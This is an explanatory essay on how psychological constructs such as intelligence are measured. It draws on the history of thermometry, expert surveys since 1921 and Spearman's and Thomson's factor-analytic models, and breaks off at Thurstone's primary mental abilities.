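# Psychological constructs whose measures multiplied without agreement on what they measure

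## What a psychological construct is and what convergence would look like

Psychological measurement assigns people scores on attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, extraversion or depression. Psychologists have done this for more than a century, using tests, questionnaires, ratings and laboratory tasks. Their measures have become more consistent and far more numerous, but researchers still disagree about what the scores represent. Physicists, by contrast, worked on the thermometer for a long time and eventually agreed on both the readings and what they represent. How close psychologists have come to this depends on what one counts as agreement.

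Researchers now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. They want to measure the "capability" of AI systems and their "alignment" (roughly, whether a system behaves as its developers intend), but they have no agreed standard for checking a proposed measure.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A *construct* is an unobserved attribute that psychologists infer from behaviour or answers. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, define the term more broadly, as a postulated property or process that researchers assume scores reflect, and they apply it to groups and situations as well as persons. A *measure* is a test, task or questionnaire meant to yield a score for a construct. For example, a short vocabulary test might present forty words with five possible definitions each and give one point for every right choice. The test is the measure. The construct might be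 vocabulary, verbal ability or intelligence, and the forty words alone do not determine which.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure's scores. If the vocabulary test is reliable, a child who takes it on two successive Mondays should get about the same score both times, and the odd-numbered words should rank a class of children in much the same order as the even-numbered words. Classical test theory, the statistical framework behind the usual reliability figures, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, var(T)/var(X). Despite its name, a true score is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test, not the amount of the construct that the person has. If the print were so small that children with weak eyesight misread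 the words, the true scores would partly reflect eyesight, but reliability could still be excellent.

Reliability therefore does not guarantee *validity*, which is whether a measure captures what it is said to capture (psychologists still dispute the exact definition). But reliability does limit how well a test can predict other things. Hoyle and colleagues explain that, under the assumptions of classical test theory, the correlation between a test and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A vocabulary test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.90 with any such criterion.

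Most psychological measurement relies on a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable included in a statistical model to explain the observed scores. Hoyle and colleagues illustrate the idea with three ways of judging the temperature of a room: a mercury thermometer, a digital thermometer, and people's own sense of warmth. The readings rise and fall together, although none affects the others, because all three depend on the room's temperature. If that temperature were held constant, the correlations would vanish. In the same way, under a latent variable model of the vocabulary test, a child who knows "arduous" is more likely to know "candid" because both answers depend on the same underlying level. Among children at the same level, whether a child knows one word would not help predict whether they know the other. Factor analysis is a family of methods that summarise the correlations among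 many scores using a few latent variables, called factors.

The latent variable is a hypothesis, and researchers have to defend it like any other. One could instead treat the forty words as a sample of all the words in the language, so that the score estimates how many of them a child knows. This is an inference from a sample to a total, as in an opinion poll, and it doesn't require assuming a hidden cause. The same statistical model can follow from both accounts, which makes it hard to determine the nature of a construct from the data.

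*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in different groups or periods. If the list includes "wicket", English children will tend to do better on that item than American children with equally large vocabularies, and enough such items would make it misleading to compare the two groups' averages. Psychologists check for this problem by fitting the same model in both groups and comparing its parameters, such as how strongly each item depends on the latent variable and what score the model predicts at a given level of that variable. Equal parameters are evidence of invariance, but they don't establish that the measure captures the same construct in both groups. Hoyle and colleagues point out that personality questions in one group and intelligence questions in the other could pass the check, because it compares only the model's structure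 and numbers.

Researchers usually argue for validity by comparing several measures. If the forty-word test captures vocabulary, its scores should agree with those from a picture-naming test or a test in which children write their own definitions. Agreement between measures of the same construct is called *convergent validity*. The scores should agree much less with measures of something else, such as handwriting speed, and that lack of agreement is called *discriminant validity*. Both are part of construct validation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that in construct validation, a model predicts which correlations should appear if the measures share an attribute. It also cautions that a good fit between answers and a statistical model is not enough to establish what a questionnaire measures.

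### The circularity

All these comparisons are between one measure and another. Checking a measure directly would seem to require the true value of the attribute, which only a measure could supply. An examiner could in principle find out how many words a person knows by going through the dictionary, but verbal ability and intelligence have no comparable list to test. A longer test or a teacher's rating might serve as the standard, but its accuracy would be in doubt for the same reason.

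The difficulty also arises in physics. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning "concerned with laws". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains that we want to measure a quantity X, which we cannot observe, so we infer it from a quantity Y, which we can. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y). But to find or test the form of f by experiment, we would need values of both Y and X, and we don't yet have values of X. People trying to build the first thermometers faced this problem, with temperature as X and the height of a liquid column as Y.

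### How thermometry got out of it

Temperature measurement began with sensation. People could tell hot from cold, though roughly and inconsistently, and they noticed that fluids expanded and contracted more or less in line with what they felt. This allowed them to build a thermoscope, which ranks things from colder to hotter without assigning numbers. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, observes that even this first step required a theoretical leap, because the device and the senses sometimes disagreed. A cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the reverse. Investigators trusted the instrument over their senses, although their only initial reason for trusting it was that it broadly matched sensation.

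A numerical temperature scale needed *fixed points*, benchmark phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage quoted in the NYU notes, that thermometer makers graduated their instruments by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another." The freezing and boiling of water eventually became the usual benchmarks, but that they were fixed was an assumption that needed checking, and water turned out not to always boil at the same temperature, even at constant pressure.

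Fixed points also didn't settle how to measure the temperatures between them. Thermometers made with different liquids, all marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, disagreed in the middle of the scale. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26, according to figures in the NYU notes. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc proposed testing the liquids by mixing equal amounts of water from the two fixed points, since the real temperature of the mixture should be halfway between them. On his 80-degree scale the midpoint was 40, and mercury came closest with 38.6, against 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water. But the test assumed that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees at every point of the scale. The chemist John Dalton denied this in 1808, and settling the dispute would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

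In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other in the same circumstances, without trying to show that any of them gave the real temperature. Chang calls this condition comparability. Mercury thermometers failed to meet it at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one in ordinary glass read 354. By contrast, two air thermometers with quite different starting pressures stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees.

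The test is attractive because it presupposes little. De Luc had needed a theory of how water takes up heat, whereas Regnault needed little more than the principle that a real property has a single value in a given situation. Because it assumed so little, the test served mainly to eliminate candidates. The NYU notes suggest that several types of thermometer might each have passed while differing from one another, or that none might have passed. Agreement over a finite number of trials could not be final either. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that there was always some further condition to vary, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough. In the terms introduced above, comparability is closer to reliability than to validity.

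In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, granted in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* that the air thermometer met every practical need, but he described its scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" because it depended on the behaviour of a particular substance. He based an alternative on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the most work obtainable from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. Thomson therefore proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat passing from one body to another one degree colder would yield the same maximum amount of work anywhere on the scale.

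He soon had to revise the definition. Carnot's theory treated heat as something that passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel, and James Joule's work persuaded Thomson that an engine converts part of the heat into work. His second definition, of 1854, made the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat taken in at one to the heat given out at the other in an ideal reversible engine:

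T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build such an engine, so physicists corrected real thermometers by reference to an ideal gas, an imaginary gas whose thermometer would show absolute temperature exactly. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, so the amount a real gas cooled indicated how far it differed from an ideal one. The corrections were small, about 0.4 of a degree for an air thermometer at 300 degrees in the figures that the NYU notes reproduce.

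Even here the reasoning was circular, because calculating the correction required the absolute temperature that the correction was meant to supply. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by repeating the correction. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v volume, R a constant, T absolute temperature and φ the gas's departure from the ideal. They estimated φ by using the air thermometer's reading in place of T, which was permissible because the two were already close. They could then recalibrate the thermometer with the estimated φ, take better readings and correct again. A single round is not enough to justify the result, because one has to see that the corrections shrink and that thermometers with different gases approach the same values.

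### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*. Isaac quotes his definition of it as "a process in which successive stages of knowledge ...", advance some aim of inquiry. Investigators start with a standard they have reason to think imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They relied on sensation to validate the thermoscope, for example, and later used the thermoscope to correct sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting circle is not vicious. The questions of what temperature is and what counts as measuring it cannot be answered separately, but investigators can refine the two answers together.

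Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit's work on mixtures is a small example. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature disturbed the result. He could avoid this by first bringing the vessel to the temperature of the mixture, but he did not yet know that temperature. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating. Each round leaves a smaller error. Other philosophers have applied the idea outside physics. Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, uses it to argue that psychological research on infants' understanding of false beliefs can advance despite many failed replications, and Elgin, in *Iterative Explication*, extends it to the refinement of concepts.

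Iteration may not succeed. The NYU notes compare it with Newton's method for finding where a function f equals zero, which repeatedly improves a guess xₙ by the rule xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ). The guesses converge quickly if the first one is good, but may never converge if it is bad. Thermometry had a good start because sensation and the expansion of fluids already agreed over most of the range that people cared about, and investigators could hold a bath of liquid steady while they compared instruments in it. Psychologists cannot hold a person's anxiety or intelligence at a chosen level while they try out another test.

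### What agreement among instruments is evidence for

Chang concludes from his history that progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth." Nobody can compare a reading with the temperature itself, so he judges progress by qualities that scientists can inspect, such as consistency and scope.

A causal reading of the same history allows a stronger conclusion. Fire makes things feel hotter, snow makes them feel colder, and heat melts ice and expands mercury. Each of these effects has many causes, but the way they occur together suggests that they share one, and "temperature" names whatever that cause turns out to be. On this view, agreement among instruments matters as evidence of a common cause. If devices that work on different principles give the same reading, the simplest explanation is that they respond to the same thing.

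The measurement of very high temperatures illustrates this reasoning. The potter Josiah Wedgwood gauged the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a heated object took to cool or extending the air thermometer to higher temperatures. None of these had a better foundation than Wedgwood's clay. Chang, as quoted in the NYU notes, concludes that "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." That agreement was a good reason to abandon the clay because it was a sign that the other methods' readings had a common cause.

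Such agreement was still not proof that the instruments measured the same property, because two distinct properties may rise and fall together over the range that anyone has examined. Among schoolchildren, foot length would agree tolerably well with scores on a vocabulary test, because both increase with age. The evidence becomes stronger as the instruments differ more in design and are compared over a wider range of conditions. Comparing children of the same age, for example, would show that foot length does not measure vocabulary.

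Isaac makes the strongest case for a realist view of agreement. In the early twentieth century, physicists determined Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a fixed amount of any substance, from the jostling of grains suspended in liquid, the charge on oil drops, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different assumptions but gave the same value. Isaac concludes that this agreement reveals a stable feature of the world, although the theory describing that feature may prove wrong. The argument does not carry over to psychology without further work. It applies only to measurements on scales where distances between values are meaningful, and it requires precise agreement in value. For most psychological tests, nobody has shown that the scores form such a scale. The usual evidence of agreement is a correlation, which can be high even when two tests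 give the same person quite different values.

### Three kinds of convergence

Each body of evidence in the following sections is judged by three kinds of convergence, which the thermometer's history helps to distinguish. *Convergence of readings* means that scores from different measures agree. *Convergence of practice* means that researchers settle on shared measures. *Convergence of meaning* means that researchers agree on what attribute they are measuring.

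In thermometry, readings and practice converged before physicists agreed on what temperature meant. Regnault had shown by 1847 that air thermometers agreed closely with each other. A year later Thomson reported that investigators generally took the air thermometer as their standard, but in the same paper he called the theory of thermometry far from satisfactory. Physicists still disagreed on whether heat was a fluid, called caloric, or a motion of particles, and Thomson thought it "probably impossible" to turn heat into work. The air thermometer was a good instrument, but Pierre-Simon Laplace had argued for it in 1821 on the basis of the caloric theory, which physicists later rejected. Meaning converged only when Thomson's 1854 definition tied temperature to a general theory of heat and work, and experiments tied the definition to actual gases.

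The vocabulary test could show any of the three without the others. A dozen rival word lists might rank children in nearly the same order while each laboratory kept using its own. A ministry of education might require every school in the country to use one list, giving researchers a common practice even if no one had tested whether other lists agreed with it. Two psychologists might use the same forty words and get the same scores, while one interprets the scores as a record of what children have read and the other as a sign of how well they reason.

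## What experts have said intelligence is, from 1921 to today

Asking psychologists what they are measuring is one way to find out whether they agree. In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading investigators to write about the nature and measurement of intelligence and the next steps for research. Fourteen of them published answers. Later researchers have put similar questions to specialists, who have answered in essays, questionnaires and collective statements.

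### The 1921 symposium

In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Edward Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact." S. S. Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner with the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Lewis Terman equated it with abstract thinking, according to an overview by the reference publisher EBSCO. Some contributors included only knowledge and thinking in their definitions, while others added qualities such as perseverance.

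Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko point out in *Applied Intelligence* that several of these answers share two themes, learning from experience and adapting to the environment, though one could still conclude that there were as many definitions as experts. Thorndike expected psychologists to agree about ninety per cent of the time when sorting human behaviour into matters of intellect, character, skill, taste or temperament, but to agree rarely if they tried to draw absolute boundaries.

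Some of the disagreement was about facts. The British psychologist Charles Spearman had argued that a single general factor contributes to performance on every mental test. Colvin rejected this and described general intelligence as an average of many factors that correlate positively but imperfectly. Thorndike observed that the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and he expected such differences to remain even if all the children had the same training. He therefore advised psychologists to claim only what their tests could predict. He thought a twelve-year-old boy's score would indicate rather accurately how well he would do at book-learning, less accurately how well he would think about machines or crops, and perhaps less accurately still how well he would deal with people.

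Colvin also explained that a vocabulary test indicates children's capacity to learn only if they have all had a similar opportunity to learn the words, because the test shows what they have already learned. He complained that there were already too many mental tests, with too much in common. He hoped that a committee would combine the best parts into one recommended series, although he and his colleagues had not agreed on a definition of intelligence.

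### Boring's definition

The journalist Walter Lippmann made the lack of an agreed attribute a public objection to testing. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, argued in the *New Republic* that an intelligence test is not like a foot rule, because people had learned to isolate length from the other qualities of things. In the same magazine a year later, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring offered a definition that seemed to avoid the difficulty. (He had written his article before Lippmann's latest series appeared, so it was not a reply to it.)

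In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring observed that people differ widely in their scores on a test, cannot change those scores much by trying, and show approximately the same differences on a second test. Children improve with age but tend to keep their rank. He concluded that psychologists had to begin by defining measurable intelligence as the ability to score well on such tests. He called this definition narrow and expected to extend it after further observation.

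Defining intelligence as whatever the tests test rules out the question of validity, because nobody could then discover that the tests measure something else. If every test in use had print too small for some children, good eyesight would be part of intelligence by definition. The definition also doesn't explain what makes something an intelligence test, or which of two tests to believe when they rank the same children differently.

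Boring did not keep strictly to his own definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure. He noted that whole intelligence tests usually correlate more highly with each other than the parts of a single test do, and he explained this by a common factor that contributes to all the parts. He compared the factor to power in physics and wrote that no test measures it purely. But a test cannot be an impure measure of whatever it measures, so he was already treating intelligence as something distinct from the scores.

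Terman had already warned in the 1921 symposium against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. Sternberg and colleagues add that the definition can obstruct research even when nobody defends it openly. Psychologists often validate a new test by comparing its scores with those of an established one, so a new test that captures something the old one misses will look less valid. Similarly, if physicists had defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, they could never have found that mercury thermometers are inaccurate at high temperatures. Still, Boring's definition is as defensible a provisional starting point as sensation was in thermometry.

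### The same question in 1986

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts the 1921 question and published the answers in *What Is Intelligence?* (1986). In a chapter of that book, Sternberg and Cynthia Berg compared the two sets of answers. Reasoning, problem solving and adaptation to the environment were prominent in both, but the 1986 experts gave much more attention to metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Berg later judged in *Perspectives for viewing intellectual development throughout the life course* that the 1986 views were at least as diverse as those of 1921.

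The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had contributed a chapter, was harsher. Jensen (1987), in *Psychometric g as a Focus of Concerted Research Effort*, found "scarcely more consensus" than 65 years earlier. Jensen (1994) compared intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials released, and urged psychologists to drop the word from scientific use. He wanted researchers to study *g*, the general factor that summarises what mental tests have in common, and did not think Boring's definition solved the problem.

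In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), an exchange with Richard Haier and Sternberg, James Flynn argued that Jensen was wrong to reject the concept of intelligence merely because there was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly. Scientific theories need measured concepts so that researchers can check, for example, whether scores predict school achievement, but Flynn thought intelligence also needs a definition at a second level.

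Jensen's proposal makes the object of study more exact, because researchers can calculate a general factor from a table of correlations, but it does not determine what the factor is. As Jensen recounts in *The g Factor* (1998), Spearman speculated that *g* was a kind of mental energy and hoped that physiologists would find its physical source. Spearman wrote that the mental facts would remain facts even if physiologists never found it.

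### Surveys and collective statements

Essays show the range of opinion but not how many specialists hold each view. In September 1984 Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman mailed a 48-question survey to 1,020 members of scholarly organisations in psychology, education, sociology, behaviour genetics and cognitive science, and 661 (65 per cent) completed and returned it. Two-thirds of the respondents had written at least one article or chapter on intelligence or testing.

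In *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987), Snyderman and Rothman asked experts whether psychologists and educators agree on the kinds of behaviour that they call intelligent. Fifty-three per cent of the respondents thought so and 39.5 per cent did not. Respondents then ticked every item on a list of thirteen that they considered an important element of intelligence, and marked which of those important elements they thought the most commonly used tests fail to measure adequately. The table gives eight of the thirteen, beginning with those that respondents thought the tests measured worst.

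| Element | Called it important (%) | Of those, said tests measure it inadequately (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 59.6 | 88.3 |
| Adaptation to one's environment | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Achievement motivation | 18.9 | 71.7 |
| Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96 | 42.2 |
| Problem-solving ability | 97.7 | 27.3 |
| Abstract thinking or reasoning | 99.3 | 19.9 |
| Mental speed | 71.7 | 12.8 |
| Memory | 80.5 | 12.7 |

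Snyderman and Rothman took these answers as substantial support for the tests, since most respondents were satisfied with how they measured most of the important elements. But the tests did comparatively badly on learning and adaptation, the two themes common to the 1921 definitions. Many experts who considered the capacity to acquire knowledge part of intelligence doubted that the tests captured it, and three-quarters of those who included adaptation doubted that the tests captured adaptation. On the structure of intelligence as the tests measure it, 58 per cent favoured a general factor with narrower abilities beneath it, 13 per cent favoured entirely separate faculties, and 16 per cent thought the data did not decide the matter.

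The people who never returned the questionnaire might have held different views. Snyderman and Rothman telephoned 40 of these 266 people. Most said they were too busy or did not feel qualified, and only six expressed any dislike of the questionnaire. Their answers did not differ significantly from the respondents' on the substantive questions that enough of them answered to allow a comparison, though a sample of 40 could reveal only large differences.

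Later surveys found a similar division. Reeve and Charles (2008), who compared the opinions of experts with those of applied psychologists, found a consensus among the experts that *g* is an important predictor of real-world outcomes and that tests of it are valid and generally free from racial bias. (Snyderman and Rothman's respondents had, on average, considered the tests somewhat biased.) Reeve and Charles's experts reached no consensus on whether specific abilities, or combinations of non-cognitive traits, could predict as well as *g* alone. Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*, set out to replicate the 1984 survey. In the results they published in 2020, at most 102 experts answered any one question, too few to settle how opinion had changed.

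Two collective statements followed *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray made controversial claims about intelligence, class and race. Linda Gottfredson, a professor of educational psychology, drafted "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", which the *Wall Street Journal* printed in December 1994. Its signatories described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. They also defended claims in the book about racial differences, including a possible genetic contribution, a view that mainstream scientists now consider discredited.

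Gottfredson, who drafted the statement, had sent it to 131 researchers she regarded as experts. Fifty-two (40 per cent) signed, 48 explicitly declined, and the other 31 did neither. The refusals are hard to interpret, because a researcher could accept the definition and still decline to support the rest of the text or to join a public defence of the book.

The American Psychological Association appointed a task force, chaired by Ulric Neisser, to set out what researchers had established about intelligence and what they still disputed. In *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1995) acknowledged that no concept of intelligence had answered all the important questions or won universal assent. They mentioned that two dozen theorists in the 1986 symposium had given two dozen somewhat different definitions, but wrote that such disagreements "are not cause for dismay"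 because research rarely begins with agreed definitions, though it may eventually produce them. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands a definition before measurement starts, but it is less reassuring about a field in which specialists had been measuring intelligence for most of a century.

### Different definitions or different attributes

How much experts appear to agree depends partly on how they are asked. Within two years of each other, almost all the experts given a checklist agreed on three elements of intelligence, and experts asked for essays produced two dozen definitions. An essay lets theorists present their own theories, and editors have reason to invite people who differ. A checklist hides differences, because two experts can both tick "problem-solving ability" without agreeing on what it is or how it relates to memory.

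Experts can disagree about how to define something and still be talking about the same thing. Physicists who disagreed about the nature of heat were still measuring the same temperature. Two chapter titles from the 1986 symposium suggest different possibilities for intelligence. Lloyd Humphreys called his "Describing the Elephant", which recalls the fable of blind men who each touch a different part of one animal. Earl Hunt called his "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after the creature that Winnie-the-Pooh hunts without knowing what it looks like.

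Experts' judgments of particular cases would show better than their definitions whether they mean the same thing by "intelligence." Suppose that one child masters school material faster than her classmates but cannot solve problems that take an unfamiliar form, while another learns slowly but copes well with new situations. An expert who defines intelligence as the capacity to learn and one who defines it as adaptability might still agree on which child is more intelligent, or on what further evidence would decide it. That would suggest they were describing the same attribute. If they agreed on all the facts about the children but gave opposite verdicts, and could name no finding that would change their minds, they would be using one word for two attributes. Colvin considered his own definition substantially the same as adaptability to new problems, so he and Pintner may have differed mainly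 in wording.

None of these surveys asked experts to judge such cases. Ordinary cases would not reveal much, because experts with different attributes in mind would usually give the same verdict. Different mental abilities tend to go together, and most children who learn quickly also adapt well. A useful question would separate the abilities, such as whether a person who becomes more creative but reasons no differently has become more intelligent.

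*The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* argues that researchers who seek the basic mental processes behind intelligence would not know if they had found them, because no empirical test identifies a process as basic.

The theories that Berg compares are the clearest sign that researchers have used the word "intelligence" for different attributes. Psychologists who develop tests want to explain why people of the same age differ. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wanted to explain how thinking changes from infancy to adolescence, and he concentrated on the forms of reasoning that most children of a given age share. Reasoning that all ten-year-olds share could not explain why one scores higher than another.

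## What correlations among mental tests show about intelligence

Even if experts cannot agree on a definition of intelligence, the scores themselves might reveal what the tests measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tasks look. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*: when a large and varied group of people takes many mental tests, nearly all the correlations between the tests are positive. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores match perfectly once put on the same scale, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one is the other turned upside down.)

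In 1904, Charles Spearman reported positive correlations among schoolchildren's scores on different tests. He explained them with a general factor, *g*, and a specific factor for each test. Some tests depended on *g* more than others. The pupils' marks in classics reflected *g* more than their ability to tell musical pitches apart did, as Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of g's*.

The scarcity of negative correlations is less surprising than it looks, because two tests that both rank people in the opposite order to a third must agree with each other. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, points out that the average correlation among n tests cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.05 for 21 tests. The correlations could still all have been close to zero, but they are not.

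### Factor analysis step by step

Suppose that several thousand adults take a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test, a puzzle with shapes and a test of copying symbols. An analyst rescales each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then assumes that a person's score on test i has two parts:

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the general factor. The *loading* λᵢ is the correlation between the test and the factor, and eᵢ stands for everything else that affects the score, such as a knack for that kind of task or a lapse of attention. The model assumes that these remainders are unrelated to g and to each other. Two tests then correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

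rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

If the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each of the other five correlations is also the product of the two tests' loadings.

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Shapes (0.6) | Symbols (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shapes (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

In practice the analyst starts with the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. To find the loading of vocabulary, one can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and shapes and divide by the correlation between arithmetic and shapes. This gives the square of the loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using arithmetic and symbols instead gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. The two routes agree because the table has a special property, which Spearman used as his test for a general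 factor:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

The three products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, and each equals 0.168. In most tables of positive correlations, the products are not equal. If shapes and symbols correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, the first product would be 0.28, and the analyst would suspect that these two tests share something that vocabulary and arithmetic lack. Real correlations contain sampling error, so nobody expects the products to be exactly equal. Computer programs estimate the loadings that best reproduce the whole table.

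A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In this example the factor accounts for 64 per cent of the differences between people in vocabulary, but only 25 per cent of the differences in copying symbols.

### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a table with this property, which Spearman treated as proof of a general factor, could arise without one. In the experiment reported in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), dice stood for the abilities of 36 imaginary boys who each took ten tests. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each boy. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several tests but never more than five, so no factor was common to all ten. The totals still passed Spearman's criterion. A perfect general factor should have given a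 value of 1, and the dice gave an average of 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from narrower factors that overlap, not that general ability was a fiction.

Thomson had chosen the overlaps so that the dice would pass. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) objected that such arrangements were arbitrary and artificial. But by then Thomson had found that he did not need to arrange the overlaps. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were, though he thought they were probably related to nerve cells. In his model, people differ in which bonds they have, and having one does not change the chance of having another. Each test draws at random on some share p of all the bonds.

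Let there be 10,000 elements, and let vocabulary draw on 64 per cent of them and arithmetic on 49 per cent. Because the draws are random, about 49 per cent of the 6,400 elements in the vocabulary test should also be among the 4,900 in the arithmetic test, which makes 3,136. If all the elements matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the geometric mean of their totals: 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. For any two tests and a pool of N elements, the expected correlation is

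rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

With shares of 0.36 for shapes and 0.25 for symbols, the other pairs work out as follows.

| Pair of tests | Elements in each | Expected to be shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, arithmetic | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary, shapes | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary, symbols | 6,400 and 2,500 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic, shapes | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
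| Arithmetic, symbols | 4,900 and 2,500 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| Shapes, symbols | 3,600 and 2,500 | 900 | 0.30 |

These are the same six correlations that Spearman's model produced, so an analyst would extract the same single factor with the same loadings. On Spearman's account, 0.64 is the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that comes from general ability, whereas on Thomson's it is the share of the mind's elements that the vocabulary test uses. In Thomson's model, fewer than 3 per cent of the elements contribute to all four tests (0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.028), and adding more tests would reduce that proportion further.

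A particular random draw can miss the expected overlap. To see how much this matters, Thomson calculated the difference between two of Spearman's products, a difference that should be zero. For an imaginary mind with six bonds, the difference had a mean of zero and a variance of 0.040. For a mind with twelve bonds, he worked through 1,078,110 cases, and the variance fell to 0.018. The variance continues to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of bonds, so a mind with many thousands of them would satisfy Spearman's condition almost perfectly.

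Thomson drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Spearman. He argued that if a few factors can reproduce the correlations, this shows that the mind has hardly any structure, because a test can draw on almost any sample of the mind's elements. He also disliked how much Spearman's method left unexplained. In the example, Spearman's model treats 75 per cent of the variance in the symbols test as peculiar to that test. In Thomson's model, only about 12 per cent of the symbols test's elements appear in none of the other three tests.

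Spearman thought that a very large number of elements would make everyone about equal, since each person's strengths and weaknesses would average out. Thomson replied that people are samples too, and that heredity and education endow some more richly than others. Spearman also objected that a high correlation would require both tests to use nearly the whole mind. Thomson answered that similar tests might draw on the same restricted region, or sub-pool, of bonds. This second answer makes the theory hard to test, because anyone free to posit a new sub-pool whenever two tests correlate unexpectedly can explain almost any result. Jensen considered the theory too vague to be directly falsified.

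Tredoux's deeper objection is that Thomson has merely broken *g* into many small parts, because a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability. On this view, the shares of bonds assigned to the tests are just the squared loadings under another name. Tredoux is right that chance alone does not produce the table of correlations. The tests must also draw on a common pool of bonds, and each bond must help on every test that uses it. But Spearman's model does not explain the loadings either, since it takes them from the correlations.

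This dispute may be partly about words, because a person's total stock of bonds would act much like a general capacity. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) shows how to estimate that total from test scores and describes it as analogous to Spearman's *g* but not equivalent to it. The paper also calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe very different brains. One property of the brain, such as the speed of its signals, could explain why the same people do well on every test if Spearman is right, but a search for that property would find nothing if Thomson is right.

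### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman's condition usually fails when a set includes several similar tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than their loadings on a general factor would predict. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s that more factors were needed to explain such cases. In 1938 he described seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, facility with numbers, spatial ability, memory and reasoning.

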